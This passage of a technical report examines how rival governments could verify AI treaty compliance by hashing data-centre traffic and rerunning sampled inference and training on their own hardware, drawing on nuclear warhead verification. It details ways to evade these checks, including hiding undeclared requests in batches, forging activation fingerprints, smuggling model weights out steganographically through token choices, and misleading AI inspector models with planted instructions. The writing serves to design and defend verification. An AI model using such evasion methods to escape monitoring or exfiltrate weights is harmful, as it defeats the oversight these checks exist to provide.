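| CIVET | Intel 186 processor and a programmable logic chip | Commercial measuring hardware |
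| System for talks between the United States, Russia and the IAEA | Five computers, with 386 and 486 processors | Many machines, and DOS or Windows |
| TRIS | 586-type processor | DOS operating system |
| UK–Norway project | 8-bit microcontroller at 16 MHz | Modern commercial chip, though the schematics and code are public |
| Princeton's IBX | 866 MHz processor running Linux | Closed processor and circuit board |
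| Princeton's IBX II | 6502 processor at 1 MHz | Still a programmable computer |

They concluded that nearly thirty years of work had not produced a viable system that both sides would accept. In the Sandia poster *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information*, Padilla similarly writes that the central problem is the difficulty of building an electronic barrier that an inspector can authenticate.

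The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in February 2026, avoided this problem by allowing inspectors to use simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) explains that inspectors had to send the equipment to the host 30 days in advance. The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination with the inspectors present, and kept it in its own facility between uses. The inspectors accepted this because the measurement revealed so little.

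### Getting rid of the complicated chip

Researchers at Princeton tried two ways around the problem. One avoids electronics during the measurement. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment based on a protocol by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston. The host secretly prepares detectors with counts that exactly complement those a genuine warhead would add. After exposure to a genuine warhead, the detectors all show the same uninformative total, while a fake produces a different pattern. The inspector decides at random which prepared detectors to use on which object, so the host can't safely prepare a special set to match a fake.

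Kütt and Glaser built IBX II, a radiation-measuring instrument, around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors, and hobbyists have reconstructed its complete circuit from photographs. The instrument sorts radiation into 12 energy ranges and uses a simple statistical test to compare the result with a template. It clearly distinguished a reference object from one with a small added source of radiation, in 150 measurements of each. Each measurement took two to three minutes. The test objects were weak laboratory sources, not weapons material.

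The processor's age is one reason to trust it. Nobody in the 1970s could have planted a trojan to defeat warhead inspection equipment that did not yet exist, and a 1 MHz processor has little capacity to hide anything. Old accelerators would offer less reassurance, because intelligence agencies had reasons to want a backdoor in Nvidia's chips long before anyone proposed an AI treaty.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit with no processor. It has about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and single transistors, that people can see, X-ray and test one by one. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal. Neutrons of different energies reach the detector at different times, and uranium-235 absorbs more of them at certain energies. The circuit counts neutrons only in agreed time windows and shows the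 total on a row of lights. The host also places a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam so that the counts don't reveal how much uranium the object contains.

In the main experiment, highly enriched uranium stood in for a real warhead component and depleted uranium for a fake. The ratio of counts between the two windows was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted uranium, a difference of about six standard deviations. The team used only data from the two days when its neutron source was stable, and it tested simple plates, which are much easier to measure than a weapon. It admits that someone could still substitute a malicious component, and that it has no procedure for certifying the detector, power supply and cables. No state has yet tried to confirm that another dismantled its warheads under an arms control agreement, so even the simplest devices have succeeded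 only in the laboratory.

### How far a GPU is from these devices

The simple instruments did better because they only count particles in a few ranges and compare the totals. Their designers could therefore remove parts until people could inspect what was left, and physical checks could replace much of the trust in the designer. GPU buyers, by contrast, want as many fast transistors as possible, on a chip that can adapt to software nobody has written yet.

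The Blackwell GPU has about 49 million times as many transistors as the 6502. An inspector who checked one transistor per second would finish the 6502 in 71 minutes and the Blackwell GPU in about 6,600 years. Automated imaging would be much faster, but the number of transistors would still be a problem, as would lookalike cells and invisible doping changes. The inspector would also need the layout, which Nvidia keeps secret.

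Warhead inspection and attestation also differ in what the parties have to trust. A warhead inspector has to trust the instrument, but because it is separate from the warhead, the inspector can assume the warhead is fake until the readings show otherwise. With attestation, the accelerator is both the object under inspection and part of the instrument, because its own circuits measure its firmware. A flexHEG device separates the two, which makes it more like the nuclear instruments. But it has to encrypt and check data at the speed of an accelerator's network, so it could not be nearly as simple as a 6502.

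Cankaya would shrink the shared part further. Even a network tap needs a sophisticated digital chip to turn pulses of light into bits, and preparing such a chip for the security agencies of just one country takes years. Cankaya therefore wants the governments to agree only on components without digital logic, such as an optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together and which both sides could check under a microscope. The splitters would send the same data to computers that each government supplied for itself, in a facility designed so that the two governments never have to trust the same chip.

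## How does a government check a computation by rerunning it on its own equipment?

A rerun of the rack's work is convincing only if State A hands over the hashes of its records before it learns which jobs State B will check. Otherwise, State A could prepare records that would pass for those jobs and run anything it wanted in the rest.

### From commitment to comparison

During the hour on 3 March, optical splitters copy the rack's traffic to hashing devices, and State B receives the hashes. Cankaya would have these devices hash the raw network packets without interpreting them, because a simple fixed circuit gives an attacker less to exploit than a programmable one. Since the devices don't identify individual requests or replies, State A also writes a manifest, an index that shows which hashes cover which request or reply. State B doesn't have to trust the manifest, because its machines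 would detect a false entry when they opened the records.

The sample has to be unpredictable. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an attacker can neither guess which message the verifier will check next nor change the odds that a given message is checked. State B could choose the sample at random after it receives the hashes. If State A worried that State B would pick the requests it was most curious about, each side could commit to a random number, reveal it later, and use the sum of the two to choose the sample.

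For each chosen request, State A supplies the input, the reply, the model's weights and the settings of the run. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, lists the settings that affect the arithmetic:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format the chip used
- how the chips divided the work among themselves
- the software versions
- the batch size, which is the number of requests a chip processes together at each step

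Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

State B also needs to know how the software chose its words. A language model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one at random, favouring high scores. The randomness comes from a seed, a number from which a program can generate the same "random" sequence again, so State B can repeat the picks if it has the seed.

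State B's machines first check the records against the hashes. In Cankaya's procedure, a missing record or one that doesn't match its hash counts as an outright failure. The machines then rerun the work by feeding the model the whole request and the recorded reply, and reading off which token it would have chosen at each position, given everything before it. They don't have the model write the reply again, because a single different token would change the rest of the text. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, note that processing a recorded reply this way is often three to five times faster than generating text.

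A different result doesn't prove cheating. State A may have used another model or declared false settings, but a chip may also have failed or the checking software may have a bug. Cankaya wants the two governments, before the agreement starts, to measure how often honest runs fail the check and to settle which further records State A must open after a mismatch.

### How many reruns are enough?

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the recorded jobs is false and State B reruns *n* of them, picked at random. As with the sampled chips, State B fails only if every pick misses, so its chance of catching at least one false job is

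P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the jobs are false and State B makes 300 checks, its chance of catching at least one false job is 1 − (0.99)³⁰⁰, or about 95.1 per cent. If only one job in a thousand is false, State B needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

| Reruns | Chance of a catch if 1% of jobs are false | Chance of a catch if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
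| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95.0% |

For 95 per cent confidence, *n* is roughly 3 divided by *p*.

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. If a rack answers 100,000 requests and 1,000 of the records are false, a random pick has a 1 in 100 chance of finding a false one. If a larger site answers 100 million requests and a million of the records are false, the chance is still 1 in 100, so 300 picks work equally well. State B can therefore rerun the same number of requests even if State A's site grows a thousandfold.

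The formula assumes a fixed share of cheating, but a treaty may need to limit the total amount. Suppose that 1,000 accelerators' worth of banned work would matter. At a site with 10,000 accelerators, that is 10 per cent of the work, and 29 checks would probably find it. At a site with 200,000, it is 0.5 per cent, and State B would need about 600 checks, which is still a small number. The negotiators would have to calculate *p* from the amount of cheating they fear. They would also have to weight the sample by how much computation each job uses, so that State A couldn't hide its cheating in a few enormous jobs.

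Repeated checks also raise the chance of detection. If someone falsifies one job in a thousand, a hundred reruns a week have only a 9.5 per cent chance of catching them in any given week, but more than a 99 per cent chance over a year. This makes reruns effective against a covert adversary, which has to avoid detection every time.

False alarms add up in the same way. If honest jobs failed the comparison once in a thousand times, 300 checks of an entirely honest data centre would have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm, and 3,000 checks would have a 95 per cent chance. State B could then act only on an unusual number of failures, and State A could hide a little cheating among the false alarms. A treaty therefore benefits greatly from reruns that match honest results exactly.

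The rerun itself takes little computing power. Cankaya considers an audit of 3,200 requests averaging 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the total is 2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000, or about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. That was roughly one hundred-thousandth of the daily work behind OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Three server processors could do it in a day, or about thirty if they had to imitate a GPU's arithmetic in software. An audit of 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each would need thousands of processors, which a government could still afford.

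A random sample covers only recorded jobs, so network taps and other measures would have to reveal any others.

### Using an accelerator that the verifier distrusts

State B may want to rerun the work on fast accelerators but have none that it trusts. China might have to use Nvidia's chips, for example, or the United States might use Huawei's to check a Huawei rack. A malicious accelerator could then return whatever result State A had claimed.

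Cankaya's remedy is to pair the accelerator with a small, simple machine that State B does trust. The small machine keeps the claimed result, sends the accelerator only the inputs, and compares the accelerator's result with the claimed one. Because the accelerator never receives the claimed result, it can't copy it and can pass only by doing the computation.

In the fast kind of rerun, the recorded reply is part of the input, so State B can't withhold it from the accelerator. State B can instead withhold a fingerprint of the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to its scores. State A would have to record this fingerprint during the original run and commit to it. Cankaya suggests a hash that nobody could guess, taken from the activations in the last layer at the last token, because those numbers depend on nearly everything the model did before.

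A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the approved model wrote the reply, however. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could produce any text and then run the declared model over it to get a valid fingerprint. State A could let a banned model answer users and have the approved one only read the answers. To catch this, State B also has to check the choice of each token against the seed. An accelerator that already holds the whole reply could invent scores that favour the recorded words. State B could prevent that by sending the reply one token at a time, each only after the accelerator has returned its scores for that position. This is slower than a single pass, but may be acceptable for a few hundred samples.

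Withholding the answer from the accelerator fails if State A, which supplies the inputs, hides the claimed fingerprint in them. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long and would fit in an unused field of a settings file. State B can insist on a fixed format for the settings and on weights whose hash it already has, but it can't control what users type, and State A could pose as a user.

Rerunning can also fail if State A's chips and State B's accelerator came from the same maker, which could have built both to give the same wrong result for certain inputs. State B would then see a perfect match. State A could use this to hide small alterations, but not a banned model's replies, because the accelerator could not reproduce those without the model's weights, which never enter the rerun facility. Rerunning also fails if the answer is easy to guess, such as the "pass" or "fail" of a safety test.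 And it does nothing to stop a malicious accelerator from stealing the weights it receives, the risk State A will care about most.

### Does the verifier need the same make of chip?

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and rounds, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Accelerators add billions of numbers in parallel, and the order varies with the chip, software version and batch size.

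To test whether these differences are random, Cankaya ran models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families on rented Nvidia GPUs, using two popular programs for running language models without modifying them. When the recorded settings stayed the same, repeated runs agreed to the last bit, even on different copies of the same chip. The exceptions were a few models in compressed integer formats, whose software let parts of the chip add to a running total in whatever order they finished.

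In a test with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, two Nvidia chips of the same generation, the H100 and H200, also gave identical results, while the older A100's results differed from both. With the right settings, an American inspector using H100s could therefore expect to reproduce work done on China's H200s exactly.

State B may not need an Nvidia chip. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of the GPU and its software. On separate blocks of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it matched the A100, L40, L40S and H100 exactly, including in a test that compared 71 million intermediate numbers. It also matched a complete pass through the model on an A100, though only for inputs of 32 and 250 tokens. The one gap was a single multiplication on the H100 for very short inputs, where Nvidia's library switches to a routine the program didn't cover.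 Turning on the H100's confidential mode didn't change the results, so a treaty could combine attestation with reruns. In principle, China could check a computation by running such a program on its own processors.

Nobody has published the same for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. To imitate Nvidia's chips, Cankaya relied on other researchers' measurements of the chips' arithmetic and, for some operations, recorded the output for every possible input. Researchers have measured two generations of AMD accelerators in a similar way. To check a Huawei rack exactly, American inspectors would need either the same kind of measurements from Ascend chips or Ascend chips of their own, from which they withhold the answers.

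Unless the rerun imitates the original hardware, using a different make of chip gives only approximately the same result. In *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), runs of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts protein structures, didn't always give the same best structure on GPUs, Google's TPUs and ordinary processors, even with the same seed. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports differences of up to 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ between two common types of ordinary processor, x86 and ARM, running the same text-processing model.

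Approximate reruns miss some changes that exact ones would catch. When Cankaya replayed an A100's work on an H100 without imitating the A100, changing the compression format produced a difference more than 20 times as large as the one between the chips, but a change of batch size was undetectable. State A could exploit this by computing undeclared requests in the same batch as declared ones. An exact rerun often exposes the extra requests because they change the rounding, although this effect disappeared for some long inputs.

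Some developers already use software that gives the same result at any batch size. According to Cankaya, the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its V4 model and reported very little slowdown. Such software makes exact reruns easier, but it also removes the trace that extra requests would leave in the results. Cankaya therefore suggests that a treaty could require software whose rounding depends on the batch size. DeepSeek would then have to give up a feature it had good reasons to build.

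### What an approximate comparison can catch

Karvonen and colleagues designed their method for verifiers who can't match the provider's chips. Their test relies on the way many programs pick tokens. The program chooses the token *i* with the highest total *ℓᵢ* + *T* · *gᵢ*, where *ℓᵢ* is the model's score for that token, *gᵢ* is a random number generated from the seed, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice.

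The verifier uses the same seed, so its random numbers are identical and only its token scores differ slightly. If it picks the recorded token, the gap at that position is zero. Otherwise, the gap is how far the recorded token trails the verifier's pick. Rounding differences in an honest run produce occasional small gaps, while a different model produces more and larger ones. The verifier averages the gaps over hundreds or thousands of tokens.

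The tests covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B and used about a million tokens for each configuration. The verifier used H200s, and the honest providers used H200s or A100s in several arrangements. More than 98 per cent of the tokens matched exactly. The method detected a model compressed to 4 bits per weight almost perfectly within 300 tokens, with a false-alarm rate of at most 1 per cent. A version that compares compressed activations needed only two tokens.

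Subtle changes were harder to detect across different chips. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, once the honest baseline mixed A100s and H200s, the standard test could no longer reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The activation test could still detect a mild compression of the model's working memory, but the provider had to record 7.25 bytes per token when it used A100s, compared with 0.28 bytes when both sides used H200s. So State B can use a different chip from State A's, but then State A must supply more evidence or State B must check more tokens.

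Swapping in an unrelated banned model should be easier to detect than these changes. A harder case would be the approved model with a little extra training, which might choose the same token nearly every time. The team didn't test that case. A 1 per cent false-alarm rate would also be too high for a treaty if State B judged each rack-hour separately, because a hundred honest rack-hours would have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. State B would need a stricter threshold and more tokens per decision.

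Without the seed, State A could hide cheating within the normal variation in a model's replies. Karvonen and colleagues showed this with a simpler test that measures only how likely the text is under the declared model. They adjusted the temperature of a compressed model so that its text looked as likely as the original model's, and the test then did little better than guessing.

Even with the seed, an approximate comparison tolerates small differences, and Rinberg and colleagues measured how much information could be hidden in them. Their attacker has taken over the servers that run a model and wants to smuggle out its weights by steganography, hiding data in ordinary-looking text. Whenever rounding leaves two tokens plausible, the attacker can choose between them to send one bit. The defender logs every request, reply and seed, and reruns a random sample on a separate trusted server.

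The team tested two Llama and two Qwen models, using 500 prompts from real chat logs and replies of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, their detector limited the hidden information to less than 0.5 per cent of what the traffic could otherwise carry. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one. The abstract gives the false-alarm rate as below 1 per cent, while the list of contributions gives 0.01 per cent, which is a large difference for anyone planning thousands of checks. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses the same threat with statistical tests that stay valid however long monitoring lasts.

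A limit of 0.5 per cent on unexplained output is better suited to protecting a model than to enforcing a treaty. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes using such a limit against undeclared work. If State A's chips are isolated and reruns explain nearly everything that leaves them, a hidden job has little room to send out its results. But if the chips send out a terabyte a day, 0.5 per cent is 5 gigabytes, and a hidden job that wrote code or analysed intelligence reports could send out its results in a tiny fraction of that. The 0.5 per cent is a worst-case estimate, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real attackers to achieve much less. Exact reruns would remove the slack from rounding, which is Cankaya's main argument for them.

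### Settling a disagreement

If State B's rerun doesn't match State A's record, each side can accuse the other of getting the arithmetic wrong. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to settle this with very little computing power. The method is meant for commercial customers who hire two providers for the same job and act as referee if the answers differ.

The referee compares the hashes that the two providers recorded at intervals and finds the first interval in which they diverge. The providers rerun that interval and record hashes more often, and this repeats until they have isolated a single step. The referee then compares their hashes for each operation in that step, such as a multiplication of two matrices, finds the first operation whose outputs differ, and computes it itself. With 20 intervals in each round, the providers repeat less than 6 per cent of the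 work, and the referee may need only tens of megabytes of memory.

The method identifies the wrong answer as long as at least one provider is honest. This is a reasonable assumption between rivals, since State A and State B are unlikely to agree on the same false result. They could redo the disputed multiplication on any computer they both accept, or each redo it on several of their own, and neither could plausibly dispute the outcome.

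Rerunning a computation works as a check only if honest machines produce results that are identical to the last bit. To make this possible, Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps, which performs additions in the same order on every chip. They tested it on four Nvidia GPUs: the T4, the RTX 3090 and two versions of the A100. With RepOps, a Llama model of about a billion parameters took 58 per cent longer to run and 67 per cent longer to train on an A100. An 8-billion-parameter model took about twice as long to run with RepOps as without it.

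The slowdown would affect all of State A's work, because the original run has to use the fixed order too. If runs took 60 per cent longer, 10,000 accelerators would do the work of 6,250. The library also worked on only one GPU at a time, and only with 32-bit numbers, which are slower than the formats that large models usually use. Cankaya instead proposes recording the settings and imitating the chip, which moves the extra work to the small sample that the verifier reruns.

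### Rerunning part of a training run

Training is harder to sample than answering requests, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. The solution is to save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and everything else needed to resume training. State B can then start from one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next with the recorded data, and compare the resulting weights with the saved ones. A false segment anywhere in the run would fail this test, even if the rest of the run was reported accurately.

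*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) described checking the transitions between hashed checkpoints, and noted that checking more of them gives more assurance but takes more computation. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed this kind of check for treaties between governments. Each chip would occasionally log a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a transcript of the training, including the data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors would sample the chips and confirm that retraining from the transcript would very probably produce the logged snapshots.

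Shavit's design relies on the chips' firmware to log accurately and on hardware features to attest to it, so it depends on the chip makers as any attestation does, though the retraining itself does not depend on them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that partial reruns in a data centre both sides trust could verify practically every property of a training run, including the model's design and the training data.

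Suppose that State A trains a model on 10,000 accelerators for 90 days, in 100,000 steps. That is 21.6 million accelerator-hours, or 216 per step. State B has 100 similar accelerators and would need about 25 years to repeat the whole run. Rerunning a single step would take it a little over two hours, and rerunning 300 would take 27 days. If State A had falsified 1 per cent of the steps, 300 reruns would catch it with 95 per cent probability. If State A had used banned data in only 100 steps, State B would need about 3,000 reruns for the same probability, which would take nine months. Subtle violations therefore take much more computing to find in training than in a large stream of short requests.

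The checks also require a lot of storage. Arun and colleagues note that a common training method keeps extra data twice the size of the weights. For a terabyte of weights, a checkpoint would be about three terabytes, and saving one at each of 100,000 steps would take 300 petabytes. State A could hash the checkpoint at every step but save only every hundredth one, which would reduce storage to three petabytes. When State B picked a step, State A would recreate the missing checkpoint by retraining from the last saved one. This would work only if retraining gave exactly the same weights.

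*SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking researchers' claims about their training runs, saves space differently. After each pass through the data, the researcher commits to the checkpoints by hashing them. A random draw then selects the segments to check, and the researcher deletes the rest. The draw uses a number that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. Two governments could adopt the schedule without the blockchain if State B sent its choice of segments every few days, but State B could never go back to a deleted segment if it became suspicious later.

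Most training isn't exactly repeatable, so several schemes accept a rerun whose weights end up close to the recorded ones. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes retraining random segments, along with any that look suspicious, and checking that the weights land within a set distance of the recorded ones. SciCheck measures that distance relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. But a forger can aim for weights that fall within the tolerance. Arun and colleagues report that other researchers have found many practical attacks on Proof-of-Learning, an influential scheme from 2021, and they consider such methods suitable only for low-value work.

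Exact training reruns are possible, at least for small models. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose entire training run can be reproduced bit for bit on CPUs, Nvidia GPUs and Apple GPUs. The training run uses RepOps, and the model's developers published a checkpoint for every 100 steps and software that lets anyone rerun any step on consumer hardware. The most important matrix operations were several times slower than in a standard setup, and few frontier developers would voluntarily accept that slowdown.

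Cankaya tested the cheaper approach only on running finished models, not on training them. Some common training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order, so a rerun may not match exactly. Cankaya reports that developers of the largest models already prefer software with a fixed order because it makes training more stable. If so, requiring it by treaty would mostly mean that State A had to keep better records, but someone would still have to show that a training run spread over thousands of accelerators can be repeated exactly on a few.

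## Where can a rerun take place without giving away secrets?

A rerun needs the model's weights and the records of what users typed, the data State A most wants to hide. To check the 200 requests that State B picked from the hour on 3 March, someone's machine has to load the whole approved model and read 200 users' messages. State A can commit to this data by sending hashes, but nobody can rerun a model from its hash.

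Small secrets are harder to protect than large ones. A hidden transmitter sending a thousand bits per second would take about 250 years to copy a one-terabyte model but about 20 seconds to copy a page-long letter. One bit could reveal whether State A trained the model on intercepted phone calls. Cankaya therefore thinks leaks of fewer than ten bits could matter in a rerun facility, while a slow leak could be acceptable in an ordinary data centre under a treaty.

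### Whose machine, in whose room?

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* names three ways to rerun the computation confidentially. State A could use its own machine inside an enclosure that State B controls, or State B could use its own machine inside an enclosure that State A controls. State A could also supply a zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic proof that shows it did the computation correctly and that reveals nothing else about the computation.

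If State A brings its own machine, its weights stay on hardware that it trusts, but State B has little reason to believe the result. Even 100,000 replies would fit on a memory stick, so the machine could arrive with all of them and repeat whichever one State B asked about. State B could try to prevent this by clearing the machine first. Cankaya describes a method for data centre servers in which the checker fills all the memory with random data and then asks for random pieces of it, which the machine can return in time only if it stored them. This would take tens of minutes for the main memory of a group of servers and hours for the disks. State B could then let in only a model and inputs that matched their hashes, though State A might have built extra storage into its chips. State A would also have to worry that State B had hidden antennas or power sensors in the enclosure to pick up traces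 of the calculation.

If State B brings the machine, it can trust the calculation, but State A has to assume that the machine is designed to steal the weights. State A would rely on its enclosure to let out only the verdict, and could never return the machine. State B would have to leave its machine in a rival's building, where State A could open it or replace its verdict with a false one. The designers of instruments for inspecting warheads faced much the same conflict, since each side wanted to be the last to examine the device in private.

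### Cankaya's rerun facility

Cankaya proposes putting machines from both governments and a third party in one facility. It would be inside State A's data centre, so that secret data never left the site, even in encrypted form, and might fill only three server racks. Each party would supply a small cluster that it regards as its trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. The clusters should have different suppliers and share as little code as possible, because a flaw common to all three could let an attacker fool them all at once.

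State B starts a check by sending in the hashes of the records it has chosen. The hashes travel over a one-way optical link, which has a laser but no light detector at State B's end, and a detector but no laser at the other. A component between the two ends lets light pass in only one direction. State A also attaches optical splitters on both sides of that component and watches for any light coming back.

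State A then supplies the records behind the hashes, along with the model and the run's settings. Splitters copy everything to all three clusters, so State A can't send different versions to its own cluster and State B's. Each cluster reassembles the captured network traffic, checks it against the hashes and reruns the work. A cluster can use fast accelerators that its owner distrusts, as long as a small trusted machine withholds the claimed result from them.

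Next, the clusters apply the treaty's rules. They can easily compare a model's hash with an approved list, but deciding whether someone used an approved model for a banned purpose, such as a fraud campaign, takes judgement. Cankaya suggests using AI models as inspectors for this. But a user could write a message with instructions meant to mislead the inspector. Honest clusters would also disagree unless they all ran the same inspector in exactly the same way, in which case one misleading message could fool all three.

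The clusters compare their verdicts before anything leaves the facility, and all three have to agree. If two were enough, State B could work with a friendly third party to approve an output that contained State A's secrets, or State A could do the same to approve a false pass. Requiring all three to agree lets any party block a verdict, so no two can forge one.

Even an agreed verdict could carry a hidden message if State B's cluster varied the timing or wavelength of the light that transmits it. State A's equipment therefore converts the light into an electrical signal and resends the same bits with its own laser, in batches or at random times. To let State B check that this equipment hasn't changed the verdict, a splitter returns a copy of the outgoing light to State B's cluster, which compares it with what it sent. The output can be just the list of hashes that State B sent in if the records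 pass, or the hashes of the suspicious records if they fail.

Both governments would have to trust only the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosure. Cankaya wants the optical parts to be easy to swap, so that either side can take one to a laboratory at very short notice. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply the same approach to the network taps that hash a data centre's traffic. Their design uses splitters and generates any random numbers it needs through a digital coin flip to which both sides contribute. They expect that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months with relatively cheap parts.

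The rerun facility is still a proposal, and Cankaya lists several unsolved problems. The clusters need electricity, but a power line can also carry signals out. If the clusters disagree, somebody needs a secure way to report it. The right number of facilities is also unclear. One in every data centre would keep the data on site but create more places that might leak. A few shared facilities would be easier to guard, but the secrets would have to be moved to them.

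### How much can a deliberate fault reveal?

Because the clusters must agree on a verdict, State B has a way to steal very small secrets. It could program its cluster to return a wrong verdict whenever a user's message mentioned a certain person. The clusters would disagree, no verdict would come out, and State B would know that the name had appeared. Each such fault can reveal one bit. Cankaya proposes that the governments agree in advance on an acceptable rate of faults and treat anything above it as suspicious.

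That limit has to be low, because State B can also learn something from which reruns failed. Suppose that the facility releases a separate verdict for each of 3,000 reruns and tolerates up to *k* faults. State B's cluster can choose any pattern of up to *k* failures, so the most it can send, in bits, is

log₂[C(3000, 0) + C(3000, 1) + … + C(3000, *k*)],

where C(3000, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* reruns out of 3,000. Three faults could carry about 32 bits, and 33 faults could carry a 256-bit encryption key. If the facility instead released one combined verdict for every 300 reruns, State B's cluster would have only ten chances to send a signal and could send at most ten bits. The drawback is that a single fault, even an honest one, would hold up 300 results.

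State A could disguise cheating as faults. If it had falsified one job in a thousand, about three of the 3,000 reruns should fail. State A's cluster could dispute each of those verdicts, and State B would see a disagreement instead of a violation. If the limit were three faults and no others occurred, State A would have about a 65 per cent chance of staying within it. If it had falsified one job in a hundred, about 30 reruns would fail, and it could not plausibly dispute them all.

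A fault, like a mismatched rerun, doesn't show which side caused it, or whether anyone did. Cankaya leaves the governments to decide what an investigation would involve.

### A data centre in neutral territory

Harack and colleagues propose doing the checking in a data centre that both governments help to build, inspect and monitor. A third country or an international institution would run it, preferably in a country that isn't closely aligned with either side. State A would encrypt its records and send them there. The centre's machines would check them against the hashes that State A had already handed over, run the agreed tests, report the result to both governments and delete the data.

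The data could be encrypted in transit with two keys, one from each government, so that neither could read a copy alone. Harack and colleagues also suggest applying this to new models. State A's data centre would encrypt a model with both keys as it left the machines that trained it, and State A could not use the model until it had passed the tests and State B had released its key. State A might refuse to give State B that much control over a very expensive product.

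The neutral centre would protect the verifier's secrets better than Cankaya's facility would. In Cankaya's design, splitters copy every input to all three clusters, including the one that State A built. If State B tested whether a model knew how to make biological weapons, its secret questions would reach State A's machine inside State A's building. This hardly matters for reruns, which use State A's own records, but it matters for decisions about whether to approve a new model.

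State A would take a greater risk by sending its secrets abroad, because the host country could seize the building. Harack and colleagues think each government might want the right to wipe or destroy every device there that can store data. They also suggest building several centres in different countries, so that no single host could win concessions by threatening to close its centre. However, a government that could destroy the machines at any time could also stop the checks just before they exposed it.

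When automated checks give an unclear answer, human assessors could look at the data. Their memories can't be wiped like a computer's, so the agreement would have to control what they said and where they went afterwards. Harack and colleagues suggest letting assessors report only one bit per judgement, perhaps with a flag that observers can see from far outside the building. For the most sensitive data, assessors might have to live in an isolated place for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

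In 2025 Harack and colleagues thought governments could plausibly start building such a centre immediately, although some of its security problems had no publicly known robust solution. They believed that no civilian AI data centre could then withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities, and that reaching that level of security would take years of intense work. Cutting off all communications would help keep secrets in but make the centre harder to monitor, because the sensors that detect tampering have to report to someone outside.

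### Why a commercial TEE brings the maker back

The neutral centre would run its checks under confidential computing to hide each government's data from the other. Harack and colleagues say this is the only part of their scheme that strictly needs confidential computing. They use the term broadly, for any technology that lets several parties remotely verify what a system is running, so a future product could replace today's TEEs. But if the centre used today's TEEs, both governments would again depend on the chip makers.

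If China checked an American data centre by rerunning its work on Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors, Washington could use a copy of the makers' keys to forge a report that the rerun had passed, just as it could forge one about the original rack. Forging the rerun report might even be easier, because one rerun facility could check many data centres, so Washington would need the keys for only a few machines. If the United States checked a Chinese data centre this way, China would have to load its best models onto chips from American companies.

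Guards and sensors would make it much harder to open the machines, which is one reason Harack and colleagues want both sides to monitor the hardware. But these measures would not help against a key copied at the factory.

A well-isolated room could still stop a chip from leaking secrets, whoever had made it. The room would then provide most of the protection, and the TEE would add an extra layer. Cankaya doubts that rival governments would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, similarly regard chips that belong to a handful of vendors as a liability for international verification.

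A company checking its cloud provider can more easily accept dependence on the maker. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a service that commits to intermediate results while it fine-tunes a customer's model, and later reruns random parts of the work in trusted hardware. This made training 11 to 36 per cent more expensive and required the service to store 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 examples used to train a 14-billion-parameter model. A similar procedure could work under a treaty if both governments supplied the machines for the reruns, as in Cankaya's facility.

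### What zero-knowledge proofs would replace

With a zero-knowledge proof, State B's machines would never handle State A's secrets. State A would redo the sampled work on its own hardware and produce a short file that State B could check in seconds. Cankaya treats such proofs as a second plan, to use if they become practical enough.

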